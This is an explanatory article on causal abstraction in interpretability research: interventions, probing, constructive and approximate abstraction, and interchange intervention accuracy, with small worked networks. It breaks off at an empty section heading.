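# Causal abstraction and the search for the right units of analysis in neural networks

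## Neural networks as systems that can be tested by intervention

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplified description of a more detailed system. It came out of research on causality in the second half of the 2010s, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists applications to weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics. In artificial intelligence, it is used mainly in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher proposes that a network solves a task by a certain series of steps, changes something inside the network, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed those steps.

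To run such a test, a researcher must choose which part of the network to change. Single neurons are often a poor choice, even though they seem the obvious one, so much of this work has become a search for better units.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation built from many small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good, but nobody decides what any particular neuron should compute. After training, the weights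 stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the vector is (3, 4), which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A layer with a thousand neurons gives a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron. This geometric picture is useful because a quantity can vary along a direction that isn't an axis. For example, if the activations in the two-neuron layer always add up to the number of words in a sentence, the word count varies along a diagonal, and neither neuron alone is enough to determine it.

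Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update of the vector *h* like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

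*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

new *h* = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Information persists unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both downloadable models have a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that the larger one has 36 layers. Saving the larger model's residual stream once per layer therefore produces 103,680 numbers per token.

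The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the weight matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Barez and colleagues explain that this doesn't hold inside an MLP, because a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

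### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. A crude model of the weather might have three variables: the air pressure *P*, the barometer reading *B*, and whether there is a storm, *S*. The mechanism for *B* copies *P*, and the mechanism for *S* returns "yes" if *P* is below 1,000 hectopascals and "no" otherwise. If the pressure is 1,020, the barometer reads 1,020 and there is no storm.

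An intervention sets or alters part of the model from outside and lets the rest run as usual. For example, pushing the barometer's needle to 980 by hand is modeled by replacing the mechanism for *B* with the constant 980 and leaving the other mechanisms alone. The pressure is still 1,020, so there is still no storm. Setting *P* to 980 instead makes the barometer drop and the storm come. Geiger and colleagues call the replacement of a mechanism by a constant a hard intervention. They also allow soft interventions, which replace the mechanism with a different rule, such as one that makes the barometer always read 20 too high.

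Someone who only observed these three variables would find that the barometer predicts storms perfectly. They would have to intervene to learn that its reading has no effect on the weather. Interventionism, a well-established position in the philosophy of science, bases its account of causation on such interventions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, say roughly that *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of *Y*'s values, while everything else stays fixed.

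A neural network fits the definition of a causal model without any stretching. Its variables are the inputs, the neurons and the outputs, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a tiny case, a network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three neurons between input and output, and to keep the arithmetic simple it has no nonlinear functions:

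- *h*₁ = *i* + *j*
- *h*₂ = *i* + *j* + *k*
- *h*₃ = *k*
- output = 0 × *h*₁ + 1 × *h*₂ + 0 × *h*₃

On the input (1, 2, 3) the neurons take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If a researcher sets *h*₂ to 10 and lets the network finish, the output is 10. If the researcher sets *h*₁ to 10 instead, the output is still 6.

A large language model is a causal model in the same sense, but with vastly more variables. Anyone who has its weights can read every variable, set any of them to an exact value, and rerun the model as often as they like. In most sciences, unmeasured variables make causal inference difficult. Geiger, Lu and colleagues note that this problem does not arise with neural networks, since they are "completely closed and controlled systems". Nobody can hold one neuron in a living brain at an exact value and repeatedly replay the same second of thought. Geiger, Harding and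 Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the main limit with an artificial network is the amount of computation required.

### Why a complete description is not yet an explanation

A network's weights and mechanisms account for every output it will ever give, but hardly anyone thinks that a printout of the weights explains a language model. Millière and Buckner imagine writing the model out as one giant mathematical function, and they judge that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about brains. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades that even if scientists could record all neural activity at any level of detail and alter it with limitless precision, they would still be far from understanding thought. Researchers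 have this kind of access to artificial networks, and they face the same problem.

A complete description of a network has limits as an explanation. Someone who has it can answer every "what if" question correctly, but only by running the network on each case. They still don't know what to expect on inputs that nobody has tried, or which of a hundred thousand numbers mattered for the answer.

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies the steps it takes and how it represents the quantities involved. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. For artificial networks, researchers usually treat the weights and activations as the implementation and ignore the chips that run the network.

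The adding network can be described at different levels. At the computational level, it adds three numbers. At the lowest level, it is a set of twelve weights. In between, several algorithms are possible: add *i* and *j* first and then *k*, add *j* and *k* first and then *i*, or add all three at once. These algorithms differ in their intermediate steps but give the same answer on every input, so testing the outputs cannot tell them apart.

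One can read the algorithm off the weights in a network this small, but that stops working very quickly as networks grow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues discuss a small network trained on a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They report that looking at the trained weights gives no insight into whether the network works that way.

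### Why correlation is not enough

Activations may be readable even if the weights are not. A researcher who suspects that a network keeps track of the tense of a sentence can collect activation vectors from many sentences, label each one "past" or "present", and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. Probes are usually linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations, so training one amounts to searching for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense.

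Probing became very popular in the second half of the 2010s. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds. A successful probe does not guarantee this. In the adding network, a probe on *h*₁ recovers *i* + *j* without error, which looks like excellent evidence that the network adds *i* and *j* first. But *h*₁ has a weight of zero in the output, so, like the barometer, it carries information without affecting the result. The algorithm that the probe suggests is therefore wrong. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean that the pond represents the word.

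Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed their example by hand, but experiments suggest that trained networks also contain information they do not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 80 to 83 percent for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, probe accuracy across tense and two other grammatical properties fell to between 60 and 70 percent, still clearly above chance.

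A powerful probe may also learn the property by itself from unrelated clues. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. This check helps show whether the information is present, but not whether any later computation in the network depends on it.

Finding out whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect requires intervening on the model. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. To remove the property, they found the direction a linear probe used to detect it, subtracted the part of each activation vector that lay along that direction, and repeated this with new probes. How well a probe could detect a property was uncorrelated with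 how much removing it worsened the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may perform just as well after the removal because it has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Probes can also miss the layers where activations affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes on the tokens that cover the objects recover the count very well, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, replacing their activations flips the answer, although probes find little trace of the count.

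In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these features by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responds to it. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

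Some of that gap arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 percent. The probe's direction as a whole does affect what the model answers, but how closely a feature aligns with the probe is a poor guide to whether it matters for behaviour. Removing the 16 best-aligned features flipped about 6 percent of the answers. Removing the 16 that contributed most to the probe's score, a measure that also takes into account how active each feature was, flipped nearly 18 percent.

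Probes can still be useful when the aim is only to detect something, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because it may not matter then whether the detected signal is a cause. They are also an easy way to generate hypotheses, which is the use that Barez and colleagues recommend. Those hypotheses still need to be tested by intervention. The most informative interventions replace a value with a specific different one, rather than just deleting it, and compare the result with what an algorithm predicts.

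To run that comparison, we need at least a provisional idea of both which algorithm describes the network and which parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's variables. We can't test the claim that a network adds *i* and *j* first, for example, until we specify where in the network the subtotal should be. The adding network has three neurons to try, but gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 coordinates at each of 36 layers for every token, and the subtotal may lie along a direction that doesn't match any single coordinate.

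## When an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network

Once a researcher has proposed an algorithm and guessed where its variables are in the network, they need a standard for deciding whether the algorithm is a simplified description of the network. Causal abstraction requires the algorithm to predict both the network's ordinary outputs and what happens after someone intervenes on the network's internal states.

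### Exact transformation

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models with different levels of detail can both describe the same system. Their first example is total cholesterol, which doctors once thought was an important cause of heart disease. Some trials of diets that raised or lowered it found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore can't be a consistent simplification of one that has LDL and HDL as separate causes.

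Temperature works much better as a simplification. Heating a litre of gas changes the motion of about 10²² particles, but a physicist who reasons directly about temperature and pressure can get the same answer as one who tracks every particle and calculates the temperature and pressure at the end.

To state this in general, call the detailed model *L* (for low-level) and the simple one *H* (for high-level). Two functions connect them:

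- τ (tau) translates states. It takes the values of all the variables in *L* and returns a value for every variable in *H*.
- ω (omega) translates interventions. It takes an intervention on *L* and returns an intervention on *H*.

*H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Here "*L* with *i*" is the low-level model after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables after the model runs. On the left side, we intervene on the low-level model, run it, and translate the result. This must equal the result on the right side, where we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model with it.

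For example, a simpler version of the weather model with the barometer has only two variables, which record whether the pressure is low (below 1,000 hectopascals) and whether there is a storm. Setting the pressure to 980 in the detailed model causes a storm, and τ translates the resulting state into "low pressure, storm". If we instead translate the intervention first, ω turns it into "set the pressure to low", and the simple model also gives a storm.

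Rubenstein and colleagues place two conditions on ω. Every intervention on *H* must have at least one counterpart in *L*, which rules out high-level interventions that nobody could carry out. And if one low-level intervention includes all the settings of another, its translation must include all the settings of the other's translation. Their definition covers models that involve chance, so it compares probability distributions instead of single states. The version above, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use, is for models without chance.

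Some low-level interventions have no counterpart in the high-level model. *Abstracting Causal Models* by Beckers and Halpern (2018) gives an example with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each group and who wins. Fixing all 33 votes in a group translates into fixing that group's total. But forcing only voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters.

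### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive. One of their examples has two models with the same variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. In the copying model, *X*₂ copies *X*₁. In the independent model, neither variable affects the other. Suppose the copying model allows only interventions that set *X*₁, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set *X*₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", the two routes always agree, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though only the copying model has a causal link between the variables.

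The trouble comes from choosing ω freely, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ. A low-level intervention counts as setting a high-level variable to some value only if τ maps the low-level states the intervention allows onto exactly the high-level states with that value. They also require τ to map onto every high-level state, which stops the "simple" model from having states with no counterpart in the detailed one.

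They then define constructive abstraction, a stricter notion that they expect to be the most useful in practice. It requires an alignment, which has two parts:

- A partition sorts the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap. Each high-level variable gets one group, and any low-level variables that remain go into a group to be ignored.
- A value map for each group turns the values in that group into a value of the matching high-level variable.

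τ translates a state by applying each value map to its group. ω translates interventions that set whole groups in the same way. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if it is an exact transformation of *L* under this τ and ω. Geiger, Lu and colleagues, who applied the definition to neural networks in 2021, note that one only has to specify the value maps, because they determine τ.

### A worked example

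The standard example is the earlier puzzle with two pairs of shapes, the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. If the pairs are *w* and *x*, and *y* and *z*, the answer is "true" exactly when

(*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*)

Geiger, Harding and Icard write that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at the task, while pigeons and several other species have not. Some psychologists took success as a sign of symbolic thought that neural networks could not match.

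The obvious algorithm is a circuit of three equality gates. Each gate returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate *B*₁ compares *w* with *x*, gate *B*₂ compares *y* with *z*, and gate *C* compares *B*₁ with *B*₂ to produce the answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also built a small ReLU network by hand that solves the task when every input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each. The neurons in the first hidden layer are:

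- *h*₁ = ReLU(*w* − *x*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − *w*)
- *h*₃ = ReLU(*y* − *z*)
- *h*₄ = ReLU(*z* − *y*)

The second hidden layer and the output are:

- *g*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)
- *g*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)
- *g*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂)
- *g*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)
- output = ReLU(*g*₁ + *g*₂ − 0.99*g*₃ − 0.99*g*₄)

An output of 0 means "true" and a positive output means "false".

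Since ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference between *w* and *x*, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the size of the difference between *y* and *z*. The sum *g*₁ + *g*₂ is how far apart those two sizes are. If exactly one pair matches, this sum is 1, and subtracting 0.99 leaves 0.01. If both pairs match or both differ, the sum is 0, and subtracting 0.99 gives a negative number.

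The alignment assigns *h*₁ and *h*₂ to *B*₁, *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂, and the output neuron to *C*. It matches each network input to the same circuit input and ignores the second hidden layer. The value map for *B*₁ returns 1 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, which on real inputs happens only when both are 0. The map for *B*₂ does the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄. The map for *C* returns 1 if the output is 0 or less.

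The table shows what happens on two inputs, and then on the first input again after an intervention that sets *h*₁ to 1 and *h*₂ to 0.

| Run | *h*₁ to *h*₄ | *g*₁ to *g*₄ | Output | Translated *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* | Circuit's *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
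| Input (1, 1, 0, 1), with *h*₁ set to 1 and *h*₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the last row, the inputs *w* and *x* still match, but the intervention gives *h*₁ and *h*₂ the values they have when *w* is 1 and *x* is 0. The value map translates this into setting *B*₁ to 0. In the circuit, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are now both 0, so *C* switches from 0 to 1. The network's answer also switches, from "false" to "true". Setting *h*₁ to 0 and *h*₂ to 1 would work equally well, because both settings translate into the same intervention on the circuit.

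A short proof shows that the circuit is a constructive abstraction, which the three runs alone don't establish. The output depends only on the two sums *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄. Each sum is 0 or 1 on any input and after any intervention that uses values the network can reach. In all four possible cases, the output is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they are not, as gate *C* requires.

Without the minus signs in front of the 0.99s, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly return "false". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also subtract these two terms in their output formula for a larger version of the network.

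The restriction to values that the network can reach also matters. Suppose *y* and *z* match and someone sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 2, which no input produces. The two neurons are equal, so the value map would translate them to "*w* and *x* match", and the circuit would output "true". But their sum is 4, so the network's output is 4 − 3.96 = 0.04, which means "false". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the value maps for internal variables undefined for values that no input produces, so the abstraction applies only to internal states that can arise in practice. Their larger network handles three different shapes and has 81 possible inputs. Checking it requires 6,561 interventions that take values from one other input and 531,441 that take them from two, and they provide code that confirms the match. Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* presents the example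 as a programming tutorial.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations, which in this example turn the network into the circuit:

1. Marginalization ignores some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Here it removes the second hidden layer.
2. Variable merge combines each group into one variable. Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ become a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers.
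3. Value merge treats different values as the same. Here the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", and (0, 0) becomes "same".

Value merge connects to an older debate in philosophy about how specific a cause should be. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the better level of description, and merging all the shades of red into one value gives an abstraction at that level.

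### Approximate abstraction

A single exception is enough to make exact abstraction fail. The hand-built network has exceptions if its inputs can be any real numbers and the first two gates each check whether a pair of inputs is equal. On the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the numbers differ within both pairs, so the circuit outputs "true". The network outputs about 0.008, which means "false". This error occurs whenever the numbers differ within both pairs and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The circuit still describes the network well on most inputs, but it is no longer an exact abstraction.

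Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. For example, researchers have summarised maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific as a few states, one of which matches El Niño. The resulting model predicts the effects of wind on temperature reasonably well but not perfectly. To measure the error, Beckers and colleagues choose a distance between high-level states. For every allowed intervention, they translate the low-level model's result into a high-level state and measure its distance from the high-level model's result under the corresponding intervention. The error is the largest of these distances, and the abstraction is exact if it is zero.

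Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalise this into a recipe with three choices. Someone has to choose a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution *P* over interventions, and a statistic *S*, such as the average, that summarises the comparisons. The score is then

*S* over *i* drawn from *P* of Sim(τ(Run(*L* with *i*)), Run(*H* with ω(*i*)))

These choices can change the result a lot. For example, suppose a detailed model adds whole numbers, a crude model adds only multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. The detailed model adds 27 and 35 to get 62, which τ rounds down to 60, while the crude model adds 20 and 30 to get 50. The crude model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. Across all 100 pairs, its average error is 4.5, its largest error is 10, and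 it is exactly right 55% of the time.

A worst-case measure can be too strict if it includes bizarre interventions. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average, but people don't intend this when they turn up the heating. The paper therefore also defines a measure that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is. But an average can hide rare but serious failures. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input, while errors on others matter less. Most interpretability experiments use an average called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tested interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

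### When variables share neurons

The hand-built network was easy to analyse because *B*₁ and *B*₂ have separate neurons. Constructive abstraction requires this separation because its groups can't overlap. Researchers found in the 1980s that networks trained by gradient descent tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces.

Overlap is a problem outside neural networks too. Beckers and Halpern consider a moving object with a speed, a height and a mass, which a simpler model describes by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so no partition of the three variables can give each energy its own group. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, a partition always exists if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives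 examples of such abstractions with no partition.

A tiny network from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues makes the problem concrete. It takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Rounded to two decimals,

- *n*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
- *n*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂
- output = 1 if 1.28*n*₁ + 0.60*n*₂ = 2, and otherwise 0

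Suppose a researcher proposes that the network stores a copy of each bit, the first in *n*₁ and the second in *n*₂, and then checks whether both are 1. This looks promising because each bit can be determined from its neuron alone. *n*₁ is 0 or 0.34 when the first bit is 0, and 0.94 or 1.28 when it is 1. *n*₂ is −0.34 or 0 when the second bit is 0, and 0.60 or 0.94 when it is 1.

But the proposal fails when the researcher intervenes. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are 0.34 and 0.94. To change the first bit to 1, the researcher replaces *n*₁ with 1.28, its value on the input (1, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and predicts an output of 1. In the network, the weighted sum is 2.20 instead of 2, so the output is 0. Changing *n*₁ alone also disturbed the second bit, because that bit is partly in *n*₁. Putting both neurons into one group would avoid the error, but the group would be a single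 variable with four values, so the researcher couldn't change one bit without setting the other.

### Translation, interventionals and intervention algebras

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues solve this by changing the variables before grouping them. A bijective translation uses an invertible function to rewrite the complete state of a model in new variables, so it loses no information. To run the translated model, one converts the new variables to the old ones, applies the old mechanisms, and converts the result back. The original and the translation describe the same system equally well, like two maps of a town with differently tilted grids.

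For the tilted network, a suitable translation rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees:

- *m*₁ = 0.94*n*₁ − 0.34*n*₂
- *m*₂ = 0.34*n*₁ + 0.94*n*₂

Now *m*₁ equals *x*₁ and *m*₂ equals *x*₂, and the output is 1 exactly when *m*₁ + *m*₂ = 2. The researcher can change the first bit on its own by setting *m*₁. On the input (0, 1), the procedure is:

1. Let the network compute its neurons: (0.34, 0.94).
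2. Rotate them into the new coordinates: (0, 1).
3. Overwrite the first coordinate: (1, 1).
4. Rotate back: (1.28, 0.60).
5. Let the network finish. The weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts.

This intervention changes both of the original neurons, and their new values depend on what the network would otherwise have computed. Neither hard nor soft interventions can do this, because the mechanisms they put in don't depend on the old ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, which take the old mechanisms and return new ones that may depend on them.

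Interventionals in general are too loose to pick out natural parts of a model, since any way of turning one model into another with the same variables counts as one. For example, an interventional could flip whatever value a variable would have had, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Applying it twice brings back the original model, which is not how setting a variable works. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues single out sets of interventionals that combine in the same way as hard interventions, and they call such a set an intervention algebra. It has two key properties:

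- If two interventions target different variables, their order doesn't matter.
- If two interventions target the same variable, the later one completely overrides the earlier one.

A whole number can be a single variable in the original model and still contain several variables, its digits, that someone can set independently. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 0 and the hundreds digit to 9 gives 902 in either order. Changing the tens digit to 0 and then to 5 gives 452, the same result as changing it directly to 5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly define the modular features of a network as any variables that a bijective translation makes available for this kind of independent intervention. They prove that setting the new variables of any bijective translation corresponds to an intervention algebra on the original model. They deliberately leave open whether the right features are neurons,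 directions or something more complicated.

### Abstraction-under-translation

Translation and grouping can be combined. *H* is an abstraction-under-translation of *L*, relative to a class of permitted translations, if *H* is a constructive abstraction of the model that some translation in that class produces from *L*. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to bring exact, constructive and translated abstraction under one general definition. It also defines a stricter kind of constructive abstraction, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match a part of the low-level model.

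Whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network depends heavily on which translations are permitted. If the only one is the translation that changes nothing, the definition reduces to ordinary constructive abstraction. Allowing rotations is enough for the tilted network. With more flexible translations, one can find algorithms in systems that don't seem to follow them. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality in which one gate, *D*₁, checks whether *w* and *x* match, while another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies *D*₂. No separate step compares *y* with *z*. But *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal exactly when *y* and *z* match, so a translation can replace *D*₂ with a new variable that records whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. The result is the original circuit of three equality gates.

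Intervening on the translated circuit requires odd changes to the real one. Setting *B*₁ to "different" means fixing *D*₁ at "different" and rewiring *D*₂ so that it outputs whether *y* and *z* differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, because the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every such intervention. But they doubt that the algorithm would be a good explanation of how the circuit works. If there were no limits on the translation, almost any network would count as implementing almost any algorithm that gives the right answers.

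In networks trained on the hierarchical equality task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched *B*₁ and *B*₂ directly, but they found a match after a simple transformation, a rotation of a hidden layer's activation space.

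## Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states between inputs

Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether an algorithm is an abstraction of a network. They take an internal value that the network computed for one input, insert it while the network processes another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The formal definition of abstraction requires value maps from neurons to the algorithm's variables, but researchers don't need to write those maps down to perform a swap. They only need to know which input each value came from, because they can set the algorithm's variable to the value it has for that same input.

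### How a swap works

Suppose an algorithm has an intermediate variable *V*, and a researcher thinks that the network stores it at location *L*. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the value at *L*.
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace the value at *L* with the stored one and let the rest of the network run as usual.
3. Read the network's output.
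4. Run the algorithm on the base input, with *V* set to the value it has on the source input.
5. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a network adds *i* and *j* first and then adds *k*. Their base input is (1, 2, 3) and their source input is (4, 5, 6). Replacing the algorithm's base subtotal, 3, with its source subtotal, 9, changes its output from 6 to 12. If the network works this way, giving the neurons that hold the subtotal their values from the source input should also change the network's output to 12.

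None of the hidden neurons in the earlier adding network passes this test. Swapping *h*₁ or *h*₃ leaves the output at 6, and swapping *h*₂ changes it to 15.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be a coincidence, so researchers run many and report the share that succeed. If *I* is the set of inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1 / |*I*|²) × Σ over all *b*, *s* in *I* of 1[N(*b*; *L* ← *s*) = H(*b*; *V* ← *s*)]

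Here N(*b*; *L* ← *s*) is the network's answer on base *b* after *L* takes its value from source *s*, and H(*b*; *V* ← *s*) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracketed term is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so those pairs only test ordinary behaviour.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The network takes two bits and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

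- *h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂
- *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.50*x*₂
- output = "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1, and otherwise "false"

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm copies the first bit into *V*₁ and the second into *V*₂, then checks whether both are 1. The alignment assigns *h*₁ to *V*₁ and *h*₂ to *V*₂. The table shows what happens when we swap *h*₁ for base inputs whose second bit is 1.

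| Base | Source | *h*₁ from source | *h*₂ from base | Sum | Network | Algorithm | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | false | false | yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false | false | yes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | false | true | no |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | false | true | no |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | false | false | yes |
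| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | false | false | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | false | true | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true | true | yes |

If the base's second bit is 0, both the network and the algorithm output "false" for every source, which adds eight more matches. So 13 of the 16 swaps on *h*₁ succeed. The count for *h*₂ is also 13 of 16, which makes the IIA 26/32, or 81.25%.

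This score sounds better than it is, because in 24 of the 32 swaps the algorithm predicts the same answer as without the swap, so a neuron with no connection to the output would score 75%. In the other eight, the answer should change. The network's answer does change in the four swaps that should turn "true" into "false", but not in the four that should turn "false" into "true".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network for one step on one of the failed swaps. Afterwards all 32 swaps succeeded, and the answers on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. The original and retrained networks behave identically, but under this alignment the algorithm is an abstraction of only the retrained one.

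### Choosing pairs of inputs

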